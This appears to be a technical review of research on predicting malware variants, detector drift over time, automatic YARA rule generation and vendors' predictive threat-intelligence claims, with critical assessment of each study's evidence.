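The researchers had 107,201 malicious files in 13,078 families, which VirusTotal had first seen between May 2006 and January 2013. They trained on files from 2009 to 2011 and tested on files from 2012 and the first weeks of 2013. They also had 8,705 harmless files and used 80% of them for training.

Only 923 families, or 7%, were usable for the predictor. A family needed at least two members, and a feature counted only if it occurred in between five and 2,000 families. The trained network produced one vector for each of the 923 families.

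| | SESAME alone | Effect of adding 923 predicted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Later malware detected | 70% | 11 more files |
| Harmless files flagged | 9% | No more |
| Median lead time | 9 days | 9 days |
| Longest lead time | 355 days | 5 months |

The lead times in the last column must refer to the 11 extra files, because SESAME on its own detected a file 355 days ahead.

SESAME caught 70% of the later malware without any prediction, so ordinary generalisation accounted for nearly all the detections. Howard and colleagues suggest that many new files come from malware kits with a few options changed, or retain enough old material for a detector to recognise. The predictions added about one detection for every 84 vectors. The patent doesn't give the number of malicious files in the test, so the 11 files can't be converted into percentage points.

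The median lead time of nine days is short. If the lead time is counted from the end of the training period, half of the files that SESAME caught had appeared by about 9 January 2012, although the test lasted a year. A company that retrained its detector every week would have caught some of the later files anyway, by learning from related malware that appeared in the meantime. The experiment compared prediction with a detector that received no updates, which is easier to beat than one that is retrained regularly.

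The absence of new false positives is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The test included about 1,741 harmless files, of which SESAME already flagged roughly 157, leaving 1,584 on which the predictions could cause new false alarms. If the predictions caused false alarms on 0.19% of such files, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. That rate is almost twice the 0.1% limit that detectors often have to meet. SESAME itself was far above that limit. In an earlier test by AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, it caught 83.9% of the malware that Microsoft's antivirus program had missed, but flagged 27.4% of harmless files. Howard and colleagues attribute its high false-positive rates to having few harmless files for training and no list of known safe programs, both of which a company could fix. Nobody knows whether the predictions would still add detections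 to a detector with a realistic threshold.

The researchers also did not report a control that added 923 vectors merely close to known malware, such as copies of each family's latest member with random noise. Such vectors would also enlarge the region that SESAME treats as malicious, so it might have detected some of the same 11 files with them. Without that comparison, the result doesn't establish that the network learned the direction in which families change.

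The same idea may well work better with more tuning and more data. The researchers barely tuned the network or the other parameters, and they describe the results as a beginning. With 500 numbers per vector, the network would have had roughly 128,000 adjustable weights, but it had only 923 families to learn from. Families with long histories did provide several examples each.

But the malware authors in this data did not know about the predictor. An author who did could release three unusual versions to make the next prediction wrong, then return to the original code. This attack would resemble the red herrings that defeated Polygraph, and the experiment does not show how well the predictor would work against it.

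### Prediction against a regularly retrained detector

Later work on forecasting variants is scarce. Ucci and colleagues found only a couple of works on the problem in their survey, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the Charles River result. The closest successor is *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, by Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) at the antivirus company Avast and the Czech Technical University. It supplied much of what the earlier experiment lacked, including a baseline retrained for each new period.

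Bošanský and colleagues give three reasons why changes in malware might be predictable. A family that spreads quickly this week will probably still be spreading next week. Malware authors copy techniques that have worked for others. And authors whose files antivirus products detect have a motive to make small, easy changes that break the detection. The third reason is the basis for adversarial training, in which defenders try to predict variants by attacking their own detector. They shift the vector of a known malicious file slightly in the direction that makes the detector less likely to flag it, then train the detector on the result. In spam research that Bošanský and colleagues cite, a classifier that accounted for such countermoves stayed above 95% accuracy for four years, while an ordinary one fell from 97% to 75%.

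Their other method learns from changes that have already happened. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces artificial vectors while a second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. Here the generator takes a malicious file's vector from an earlier period and turns it into one that resembles the same family's files in a later period. An ordinary GAN could cheat by producing the same convincing vector for every input. To prevent this, the researchers also trained a generator G_b that works backwards in time, and penalised the pair when a round trip failed to return to the starting point:

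```
penalty = |x - G(G_b(x))| + |z - G_b(G(z))|
```

Here z is a vector from the earlier period and x is one from the later period. The trained generators transform the most recent malware into guesses about the next period's malware. The researchers also applied each learned change to other families, to imitate malware authors who copy from one another.

They tested both methods on the public EMBER2018 dataset and on 3.7 million files that Avast received in the second half of 2019. For EMBER they trained on three months and tested on the fourth, and for Avast's data they trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth. They then moved forward one period and repeated the process. They set the detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. For comparison, they also trained a detector on real malware from the test period, which would be impossible in practice but approximates the benefit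 of a perfect prediction.

| Added to the training data | Change in detection rate, EMBER2018 | Change in detection rate, Avast |
|---|---|---|
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 points | +7 points |
| GAN predictions | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Adversarial samples | -0.6 points | +0.6 points |

The GAN achieved 22% of the possible improvement on one dataset and 46% on the other. It beat the ordinary retrained detector in every test month on EMBER and in all but two test weeks on Avast's data. In the best week it added 13 points. These results are much better evidence than the 11 detections that change in malware is partly predictable, because the baseline was up to date and the test covered many periods.

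Adversarial training made the detector more robust against artificial samples of the same kind, but it hardly helped with real future malware. This is probably because the method finds the changes most harmful to one model, while malware authors face several security products and have other reasons to change their code.

The table covers only the 21 families in each dataset that changed most. Bošanský and colleagues chose them with hindsight, by measuring the distance between training and test data, whereas a company would have to guess which families were about to change. When the researchers first compared detectors on all of Avast's malware, even a perfect predictor could have improved only slightly on weekly retraining. They also reduced the 2,381 features to 100, because GANs take a lot of computation to train. In the last week of Avast's data, the GAN-trained detector had three times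 as many false positives as the ordinary one. The average gain over a whole stream of files would therefore be smaller than 3.2 points in practice.

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) addresses new malware families with only a handful of known members. Rullo used MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and summarises them in 128 numbers. He trained it on about 44,500 malicious files, including five from a target family, then tested it on ten later files from that family, and repeated this for 57 families. MalConv caught 510 of the 570 later files, and all the misses came from 23 of the families.

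For each of these, Rullo made 50 artificial vectors by shifting the vectors of harmless files along the dimensions that best separate malware from harmless software. After further training on these vectors, MalConv caught 558 of the 570 files, 48 more than before. But its false positive rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Lowering the original model's threshold would also increase both detections and false positives, so the benefit of the further training is hard to judge without knowing how many files the original model would catch at the same false positive rate.

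Rullo's method also doesn't use the order in which a family's members appeared. It adds artificial vectors in areas where a variant might fall, whereas the GAN and the Charles River network are meant to learn how a family is changing. Five hundred artificial vectors worked no better than 50, which suggests that their variety matters more than their number.

Adversarial samples did nearly as well as Phantomware in Rullo's experiment, which seems to contradict Bošanský and colleagues. False positives probably explain the difference. Bošanský and colleagues kept the false positive rate about the same for every method, while in Rullo's test the adversarial samples pushed it above 10% for three families. Adding malicious vectors near harmless files will nearly always raise the detection rate if the false positive rate isn't held constant.

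Other research studies how existing malware evolved. *Machine Learning for Malware Evolution Detection* (2021) compares models of a family's machine instructions from different periods to find when its code changed substantially. *MalTree* (2026) builds family trees for large malware collections and checks them against dates from VirusTotal. Better family histories could improve a predictor's training data, but neither method predicts what the next variant will look like.

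### Learning from the first few samples

A defender can also wait for the first copy of a variant and learn as much as possible from it, rather than guess what it will look like. The first victim gets no protection, but the defender works from a real file. In a 2019 study with Federation University Australia, the security company Trend Micro tested a model that learns each kind of malware from one example. Trend Micro's *A Machine Learning Model for Detecting Malware Outbreaks* summarises the experiment. The model is an adversarial autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, with an adversarial part that shapes the compressed form. Its input is a sandbox log that lists, in order, the system functions a program calls.

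The data consisted of 2,855 malicious and 7,541 harmless programs for macOS. Analysts found 353 distinct patterns of calls among the malicious programs, and the model trained on one example of each. It matched malware to the right pattern with a true positive rate of 99.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Three standard methods, including random forests, were ineffective with so few examples.

The test that produced these impressive figures favoured the model, because the analysts grouped the programs by the similarity of their function calls and the model used the same calls to assign programs to groups. The result therefore shows that one example is enough to recognise programs that behave almost identically. Trend Micro's summary doesn't indicate that the test programs were newer than the training examples, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a variant whose behaviour had changed.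 An earlier Trend Micro paper, *Generative Malware Outbreak Detection*, applied an adversarial autoencoder to the sequence of instructions in a program's code. It kept the instructions in order because an attacker can easily defeat a model that only counts them.

Automatic rule generators also start from a few samples, but they produce YARA rules that an analyst can read and correct. Raff, Zak and colleagues (2020) present one such generator, AutoYara, in *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering*. It looks for sequences of 8 to 1,024 bytes that are frequent in the samples. It discards those that are common in a reference collection of 600,000 files and those with little variety, such as long runs of zeros.

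AutoYara then uses biclustering to find groups of sequences that occur together in the same groups of files. Each group of sequences becomes one clause of the rule, and a file needs to satisfy only one clause. In an example from the paper, a file matches if it contains at least 20 of 27 sequences, or at least 7 of another 9. If a file contained all of these sequences, an attacker would have to remove eight to break the first clause and three to break the second. Polygraph's conjunctions failed as soon as one required string was missing. Raff and colleagues don't claim to escape the theoretical limits on learning signatures, and they acknowledge that packing defeats their tool.

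They tested rules for 20 families on all the programs VirusTotal had received in the previous 90 days, more than 90 million files. For 11 of the families, every match they checked, up to 50 per rule, belonged to the right family. A rule made from just two samples of the WannaCry ransomware matched 6,520 files. But a rule for the Petya ransomware matched at least 10,000, and 98% of those checked were harmless. A user with two or five samples would therefore have to run the rule to find out whether it matched the right family or mostly harmless files.

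A more realistic test used 24 malware families for which the security company Elastic needed rules. AutoYara usually took one or two minutes per rule, while an analyst working on the same task full-time took 10 to 60 minutes. For 22 families, AutoYara's rule stayed below Elastic's limit of 0.1% false positives. One of those rules matched no malware, and the others matched 14% to 100% of their family's files. The researchers estimate that the tool could save analysts 44% to 86% of the time they spend writing rules, which would leave them more time for the families where it fails.

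AutoYara did less well when Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPYara*, ran it on about 71,000 malicious files that an antivirus company had collected over eight years from customers in the United States, Brazil and Japan. When AutoYara produced a rule for a group of files, the rule matched on average between 67% and 90.5% of the group, depending on how the researchers had formed the groups. The average fell considerably when they included groups for which AutoYara produced no rule. Much of the problem came from AutoYara's old reference collection, and detection improved when they rebuilt it with newer files.

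The definition of a family affected false positives even more. When Ninan and colleagues grouped files by the similarity of their bytes, AutoYara's rules matched about 1% of harmless files. When they grouped files by antivirus labels, the rules matched 49% of harmless files with the original reference collection and 20% with the new one. Files with the same label can share so little code that a rule covering them all has to be very general. Their own tool, AutoPYara, chooses better starting points for the clustering and divides families into more subgroups. It raised coverage by up to 14 percentage points, and its best settings reduced false positives to 0.2% for groups based on similar bytes, still twice Elastic's limit. The coverage figures come from testing rules on the same collection used to generate them, so they measure how well a rule summarises known files and provide little evidence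 of how well it would detect the next variant.

Language models can now also write such rules. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) presents RuleLLM, which extracts information from malicious packages. Packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public collections. RuleLLM then prompts a language model to write rules in YARA and in Semgrep, a similar language for searching source code. It splits the work into smaller tasks because a model handles these better than one large request.

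*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) uses YARA for a different purpose. Some malware stops running when it detects a sandbox. A system called ABLE gives a language model the record of such a run and prompts it to write a rule with three byte patterns that mark where the malware checks its surroundings. When the sandbox runs the file again, the rule triggers an action that bypasses the check, so analysts can observe behaviour the malware would otherwise hide. ABLE's rules help collect dynamic features rather than detect malware. Both systems need a malicious specimen, so neither can produce a rule before the first copy of the malware appears, but a model that writes a rule in seconds can shorten the time from then until everyone else is protected.

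### Forecasting the number of incidents

Forecasts of how much malware an organisation will encounter have a longer record of success than forecasts of what the malware will look like. *Malware in the future* (Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017) studied 9,302 reports of malware infections over 366 weeks from a security provider that protects networks for the US Defense Department and affiliated organisations. Human analysts had verified the reports, so few are likely to be false alarms, although nobody knows how many infections the analysts missed.

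The average was about 25 incidents a week, but the number varied widely. If incidents occurred independently at a constant rate, the variance of the weekly counts would equal their mean. The actual variance was 15.29 times the mean, so the standard deviation was about 20 incidents instead of 5. Much of the variation came from bursts, periods in which incidents followed one another unusually fast.

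The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each week's count from the previous week's and gives a range of likely values. Its predictions one week ahead were reasonably accurate, which is useful for deciding how many analysts to have on duty in an ordinary week. It was least accurate during bursts, when the workload would overwhelm those analysts.

The model works because successive weeks resemble each other, the same inertia that Bošanský and colleagues mention. The number of incidents also depends on things other than attackers' behaviour. It rose over the years, closely following the number of customers whose networks the provider was watching.

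## Tests of frozen detectors on later malware

Most learned detectors are trained on past files, without forecasting what future malware will look like, and keep working for as long as new files resemble the old ones. A tester can measure how long that is by freezing a detector, so that it receives no more updates, and running it on malware that appeared later. Howard and colleagues obtained their lead times of up to 355 days this way. Many published accuracy figures come from more lenient tests.

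### Why a random split overstates predictive power

Suppose a malware family has 100 variants, released over three years. If a researcher trains a detector on a random 90% of all files, the training set will include about 90 of these variants. Many of them will be newer than the variants in the test set, so the detector may recognise a variant from the first year because it was trained on variants from the second and third, an advantage no detector has in actual use. A random split also puts some member of nearly every family into the training set, so the test set contains hardly any new families.

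The best-known measurement of this effect is now history. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. One detector, Drebin, weighs static features such as an app's permissions. The other, MaMaDroid, models which functions call which. The researchers scored both by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious:

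```
F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)
```

Here TP is the number of malicious files detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious files missed. With repeated random splits of the data into training and test sets, Drebin's F1 was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

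Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share the detector would meet in use.

The second rule matters because Android changes over time. If all the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can separate them by the version of Android they were built for, without learning what makes an app malicious. Breaking this rule raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77.

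The third rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is. For example, a detector might catch 70% of malware and flag 2% of harmless files. On 1,000 files of which 100 are malicious, it makes 70 correct detections and 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.74. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector makes 630 correct detections and two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% malware for Android, where estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

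Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 for an extended version of *TESSERACT*. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 with random splits to 0.47 with splits in time order, and the F1 of a neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Breaking the second rule lowered Drebin's score on this dataset to 0.30, so this mistake can bias a result in either direction.

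To summarise a decline in one number, both versions of the paper use the area under time (AUT), which is essentially the average of the monthly scores:

```
AUT = 1/(N-1) · sum over k of [F1(k) + F1(k+1)] / 2
```

Over 48 months, the AUT was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for the neural network. Drebin scored 0.75 in the first three months, fell to 0.31 around the start of the third year, recovered to 0.55 near the end of the fourth, then dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. Detectors evidently don't lose a fixed amount each month, so the decline over one period is a poor guide to the decline over the next.

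### Weeks and years

The current benchmark for short periods is EMBER2024. Joyce and colleagues found almost no sign of ageing over its twelve test weeks. The area under the precision-recall curve, an average of precision over all possible detection rates, was 0.997 out of 1. They removed near-identical files within each week but not between weeks, so the test set may contain close copies of training files. A real detector encounters such copies too, but recognising them is weak evidence that it can handle anything new.

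*FARM* (2026), a paper on adapting Windows classifiers, distinguishes drift between classes, as when a new family appears, from drift within a class, as when a known family changes. The EMBER2024 test set includes examples of the first kind: 2,709 files from 75 families that are absent from the training set. On these files and the test set's 303,000 harmless files, the score dropped to 0.90.

The second set, which Joyce and colleagues call the challenge set, consists of the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The detector scored 0.57 on this set. Part of the drop occurs because precision falls when malware is rarer, and malware makes up only 2% of this set, compared with half of the ordinary test set. But the detector scored 0.90 on the new-family test, where malware is even rarer, at 0.9%, so the challenge files must be much harder to recognise.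 Another measure, which doesn't depend on the proportion of malware, is the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one. It fell from 99.7% to 95.4%, so the detector ranked such pairs in the wrong order about fifteen times as often.

The challenge files come from all 64 weeks of the collection, and most are no newer than the training data, so they measure how well the detector detects evasive malware rather than how well it performs over time. In this benchmark, evasiveness hurt detection far more than twelve weeks of drift did.

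Studies covering several years show much larger declines. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (*LAMDA*, 2025) collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The detector that did best on apps from the training period, a set of decision trees, fell from an F1 of 0.97 on those apps to 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

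Nearly all the decline came from missed malware. The share of malicious apps that the detector missed rose from 1.7% to 51% and then 64%, while false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps. The operator of such a detector gets no warning that it is ageing, because it only raises fewer alarms. About 37% of the apps are malicious, and the F1 scores would be even lower with a realistic, smaller share of malware. The results also vary widely between years, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. On an older dataset with different apps, the same kind of detector missed 22% of malware one year after training and 48% after two.

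*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an app's behaviour changes less than its code, using 858,859 apps from the same years. It described each app by its static features, its behaviour in a sandbox and the pattern of calls between its functions. Detectors that used behaviour aged at least as badly as those that used static features. The decision trees' F1 with behavioural features fell from 0.85 to 0.35 on the nearer test years and 0.25 on the later ones, compared with a fall from 0.92 to 0.40 and 0.36 with static features.

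Combining feature types raised the last figure to 0.48 but didn't improve the figures for the nearer years. The 0.48 is optimistic because Kamol and colleagues report the best combination for each test period, and a company would have to choose one in advance. The two Android studies share several researchers and draw on the same public archive, so neither independently confirms the other.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on 125,921 files dated January 2019 to April 2022. It averaged F1 over ten periods, weighting each period by its number of files, which AUT does not do. Decision trees using the EMBER features scored highest on the later files, at 0.78, down from 0.99. MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52. Expert-designed features worked better on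 the later files than features learned by any of the networks.

| Study | Trained on | Detector | F1 at first | F1 on later files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Android | 2014 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 (2015–18) |
| Haque and colleagues, Android | 2013–14 | Decision trees | 0.97 | 0.59 (2016–17), 0.47 (2018–25) |
| Kamol and colleagues, Android | Earliest years | Decision trees, static features | 0.92 | 0.40, then 0.36 |
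| Ponte and colleagues, Windows | 2017 and earlier | Decision trees | 0.99 | 0.78 (2019–22) |
| Ponte and colleagues, Windows | 2017 and earlier | MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 (2019–22) |

The Windows figures mix drift with other changes. Ponte and colleagues obtained the 0.99 from a random split, so some of the fall comes from losing the advantage that such a split gives. The later files also came from a different collection, with seven malware families. The researchers used the dates written in the files, which can be forged, because VirusTotal held only a third of the files. They did discard impossible dates.

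Kan and colleagues found milder drift on Windows, with an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, but they counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products detected it. This excludes malware that many of the products miss.

The twelve-week result is more relevant than the twelve-year results to a company that retrains its detector every week. The longer studies matter for computers that rarely receive updates and for judging claims that a product doesn't need updates.

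### Frozen commercial products

Testing laboratories were evaluating frozen commercial products long before researchers studied the subject. In 2009, AV-Comparatives stopped updating 16 products and ran them on over 23,000 samples collected in one week that August, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009). Half of the products received the highest rating.

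The most recent such test listed in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015. According to *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), AV-Comparatives froze 12 products on 3 March 2015, disconnected them from the internet, and tested them on 1,463 samples of widespread malware that first appeared shortly afterwards. If a product didn't recognise a sample, the testers ran the sample to see whether the product would stop it based on its behaviour.

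Protection rates ranged from 47% to 99%. Bitdefender blocked 99% and had nine false alarms in a separate test of harmless files. ESET blocked 86% with one false alarm, and Avast blocked 67% with 77 false alarms. The laboratory gave half credit when a product asked the user what to do. Emsisoft's 76% depended heavily on this rule, because the product blocked only 53% of the samples by itself.

Manufacturers could decide at the beginning of the year whether to take part, so weaker products may have stayed away. The reports name no sponsor and don't state whether participants paid. They say the malware appeared soon after the freeze, so the figures cover the first days or weeks without updates, but they don't say how long after the freeze each sample appeared. They also don't show how much of the protection came from recognising a file and how much from stopping it once it was running.

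Disconnecting the products was controversial because many of them consult their makers' servers. AV-Comparatives dismissed this objection as a marketing excuse in its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), arguing that the servers mostly block malware that is already known, and that some products still missed some of the samples weeks later with their servers available. The objection has some merit for Microsoft's product, at least. Its 53% in 2015 measures only the part on the user's computer, and in the Bad Rabbit case the servers eventually produced the verdict.

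Comparisons between years are also risky. Microsoft's product had blocked 75% of 1,200 samples in 2014, but the two tests used different malware, so the drop to 53% doesn't prove that the product got worse.

Cylance, which sold an antivirus product built around a learned detector, claimed much longer lead times. For its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the British laboratory SE Labs ran a Cylance model from May 2015 offline in early 2018. The model stopped 43 of 45 threats, which were five variants from each of nine notorious families, including WannaCry, NotPetya and Bad Rabbit. SE Labs reported a "predictive advantage" of 11 to 33 months, averaging 25. Cylance sponsored the test and chose and supplied the models, but SE Labs selected the threats and kept them from Cylance until after testing.

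The predictive advantage is the time between a model's creation and the first sighting of a threat it blocks. By the calculation BlackBerry (2018) describes on its blog, a product from April 2016 that blocks malware from April 2018 has a predictive advantage of 24 months. In SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018), testers run a threat against progressively older versions of a product until one fails to block it or none are left.

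The oldest model in the test dated from May 2015, so a threat's score could not exceed the time between that date and the threat's appearance. All five WannaCry variants score 24 months because WannaCry appeared in May 2017. The average of 25 months therefore depends mainly on which threats SE Labs picked. The report lists a predictive advantage for all 45 threats, although the model missed two of them.

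The 43 detections are more informative, but they count as fewer than 43 independent successes because variants of one family resemble each other. The origin of the variants is also unclear. SE Labs writes in the report that all five in each family came from real attacks, but in its methodology it describes using one real file and four altered versions made in the laboratory. No lead time can be calculated for a version made in the laboratory in 2018, because it has no date of first appearance.

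To test for false alarms, SE Labs downloaded only 50 popular applications and visited only 50 popular websites. The product quarantined one application, a spreadsheet viewer, which SE Labs did not count as an error because it came bundled with potentially unwanted code. Even if the product wrongly blocked nearly 6% of applications, a sample of 50 would produce no errors about one time in twenty. Popular applications are also the most likely to have been in a detector's training data.

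SE Labs got similar results from three later Cylance models, which makes it less likely that the company had picked an unusually lucky one. But the laboratory tested no competing product from 2015, so the results do not show whether any good detector of the time would have made the same 43 detections. They do show that a model could recognise some of the most damaging malware of 2016 and 2017 without having seen it.

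### What it costs to keep a detector current

Retraining is the obvious remedy for drift, but someone has to label the new files. Kan and colleagues measured this labelling effort for Drebin and the neural network on the apps from 2015 to 2018. At one extreme, they labelled every app and retrained each month. They also tried active learning, in which an analyst labels only the files the detector is least sure about, those closest to the boundary between malicious and harmless.

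A third option is to abstain. Transcendent, a method for doing this, compares each new file with earlier files of the class the detector assigned it to. If the file looks too unusual for that class, the system gives no verdict and quarantines it for an analyst.

| Remedy over 48 months | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine (Drebin / network) | AUT, Drebin | AUT, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
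| Label the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Abstain on unfamiliar apps | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling the first 1% of files gives nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% would take 25 days spread over four years, and labelling everything would take about 2,500 days.

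However, their apps are only a sample of what a security company receives. *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) cites industry counts of more than 450,000 new malicious programs a day. Even 1% of those would be 4,500 files a day, or 56 times what an average company can label by hand, so most labels have to come from automated analysis.

Abstention requires no labels in the table, but somebody must still examine the quarantined apps. For Drebin there were 29,391, nearly three times the number of labels that the 5% labelling option required, and the AUT rose only to 0.54, a score that excludes those apps. Abstention does keep a suspicious file from running until somebody examines it, whereas a label collected at the end of the month only helps with later files.

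When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on 55% malware instead of 10%, its quarantine shrank to 10,891 apps and its AUT rose slightly, to 0.56. But without abstention, the same change nearly quadrupled Drebin's false alarms, from 3,201 to 12,053.

These experiments probably overstate the benefit of retraining, because they assume that each chosen app has a correct label by the end of the month. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Active learning also misses new kinds of malware that the detector is confident are harmless, because nobody asks for a label.

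Newer methods try to avoid manual labelling altogether. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes one of them, MORPH, as using pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct. However, a model that trains on its own mistakes can reinforce them. Any retraining also gives attackers a chance to plant misleading files in the new data.

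### Malware written without regard to the detector

The people who wrote the Android malware in these studies had no reason to evade Drebin or a set of decision trees in a university laboratory. They changed their code because Android changed, they wanted new functions, or commercial products had begun to catch their malware. The declines therefore measure how much a detector worsens when malware writers are not trying to evade it.

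Malware authors could have bought commercial products such as Bitdefender or Cylance and tested their files against them, but neither AV-Comparatives nor SE Labs could tell which samples, if any, came from authors who had. The EMBER2024 challenge set comes closest to including such authors, since its files had got past about 70 products, perhaps in some cases because their authors had tested them against those products first. Even those authors were not trying to evade the EMBER2024 model.

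A detector that resists drift can still be vulnerable to deliberate evasion. In tests by Ponte and colleagues, a small network called NGramConv had an average F1 of 0.70 on later files, better than every other detector except the decision trees. But when the researchers modified malware to get past the detectors, NGramConv scored 0.06 out of 1 for robustness, while the decision trees scored 0.80. Cylance's detector had stopped 43 of 45 later threats, but in 2019 researchers who had studied how it worked found a way to get known malware past it.

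## Predictive threat-intelligence products and the evidence for their claims

SE Labs could test Cylance's claim because Cylance sold a program, and a laboratory can run an old program on new malware. Many products that vendors now call "predictive" or "preemptive" supply information instead, such as detection rules, lists of suspicious domains, or risk scores for a customer's computers. Nobody can check one of these products without a dated record of its predictions.

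Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, generates detection rules, which it describes in a launch post, *Transforming Malware Defense for the AI Era*, and a data sheet, *Malware Intelligence*. Bfore (formerly BforeAI) and Silent Push sell lists of domains and servers that they expect attackers to use. Bfore makes its claims in *Transform Reactive Security into Predictive Cyber Defense*. LaPorte describes Silent Push's product in *Anticipating the Unseen* (2024), a report for Lionfish Tech Advisors, which also helps technology companies market their products. Trend Micro (now TrendAI for its business products) forecasts which computers will encounter malware, using a method explained in *Beaver* (Balduzzi, Reyes and colleagues, 2025).

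| Vendor | Inputs | Output | Customer's action | Accuracy or lead time, according to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | Over 1.5 million new malware samples a day, 15 years of threat data | YARA rules for a threat and its variants | Scan files, email and downloads | "3x reduction in triage time"; no detection rate |
| Bfore | Domains, hosting, certificates, address lookups | Feed of suspected malicious domains and servers | Add the feed to security tools, investigate | Up to 9 months' lead, 82% "early hit rate", 0.05% false positives |
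| Silent Push | Its own scans of internet addresses and domains | "Indicators of Future Attack", risk scores | Block or investigate | "Remarkable accuracy" in LaPorte's report; no figures |
| TrendAI | 30 days of a computer's web and program activity | Risk scores for six kinds of malware | Patch or isolate risky computers, train their users | Up to 30 days' lead, F1 above 0.9 |

### Rules for coming variants

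Recorded Future says its customers can predict how a piece of malware will evolve, but the process it describes starts from malware already in its collection. The product finds patterns in the samples, writes a YARA rule and checks the rule against known harmless files. AutoYara does much the same. This process does not predict what the next variant will change, which the research on forecasting variants aimed to do.

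Most of the published benefits are time savings. Recorded Future claims in its data sheet that teams save an average of 11 hours a week and detect variants better, but it gives no figure for the improvement in detection. It could produce one by freezing its rules and running them on files that appear later, as testers have done with antivirus products.

### Lists of domains and servers

Attackers need domains to host downloads and phishing pages, and to give malware an address for fetching commands. They must register a domain before using it, which gives defenders some time. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) measured the gap between registration and first sighting on VirusTotal for 1.16 million attack domains. The median gap was 60 days, but about 30% of the domains appeared within a week and 10% took more than 403 days.

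These figures make Bfore's nine-month lead less impressive. Listing every newly registered domain would flag these attack domains a median of 60 days early, and a tenth of them more than 13 months early, but it would also flag every harmless new domain. A long lead time is evidence of skill only if the list is also short and mostly correct.

Bfore doesn't define its accuracy figures well enough to settle this. The 0.05% could be the share of harmless domains that Bfore flags or the share of its list that is wrong. The 82% "early hit rate" could mean that 82% of its predictions came true or that it found 82% of known threats early. In the second case, the number of wrong predictions would be unknown. According to a footnote, the nine-month figure is based on customer deployments, and results may vary.

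Silent Push relies on attackers' habits. LaPorte says attackers tend to reuse naming conventions, hosting companies and nameservers (the servers that translate a domain name into an internet address). A new server that fits a known attacker's pattern is therefore suspicious before anyone has used it in an attack. LaPorte offers no measurements, but academic research supports the basic idea.

### PREDATOR

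The main example is PREDATOR, which evaluates domains at registration. *Early Detection of Spam-Related Activity* (Hao, 2014) describes the system in detail, and *PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) is the peer-reviewed version. The system exploits spammers' need to buy many domains at a time because they quickly lose them to blocklists.

In March 2012, customers of the registrar Moniker registered 126 .com domains within five minutes, and 125 of them later appeared on blocklists or in a spam trap. Many of the names were very similar, but they were not all listed at the same time. For example, "askhomelenders" was listed after 6 days and "asklenderhome" after 92.

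PREDATOR uses 22 kinds of feature in three groups:

- The domain's profile includes its registrar, its nameservers, the time and length of the registration, and the characters in its name. It also includes the number of single-character edits that separate the name from known spam domains.
- The domain's history covers whether the name is new or had expired, and how long it lay unused.
- The batch features describe the other domains registered through the same registrar in the same five minutes. They include how similar the names are and how improbable a batch of that size is, given the registrar's usual business.

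Most of these features are weak predictors on their own. Of the domain names re-registered some time after they had expired, 1.34% were spam domains. The share rose to 7.7% for names that had been unused for less than three months and were re-registered in an unusually large batch.

To combine the features, PREDATOR learns several sets of weights and uses the highest of the resulting scores:

```
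score(x) = max over k of (w_k · x)
```

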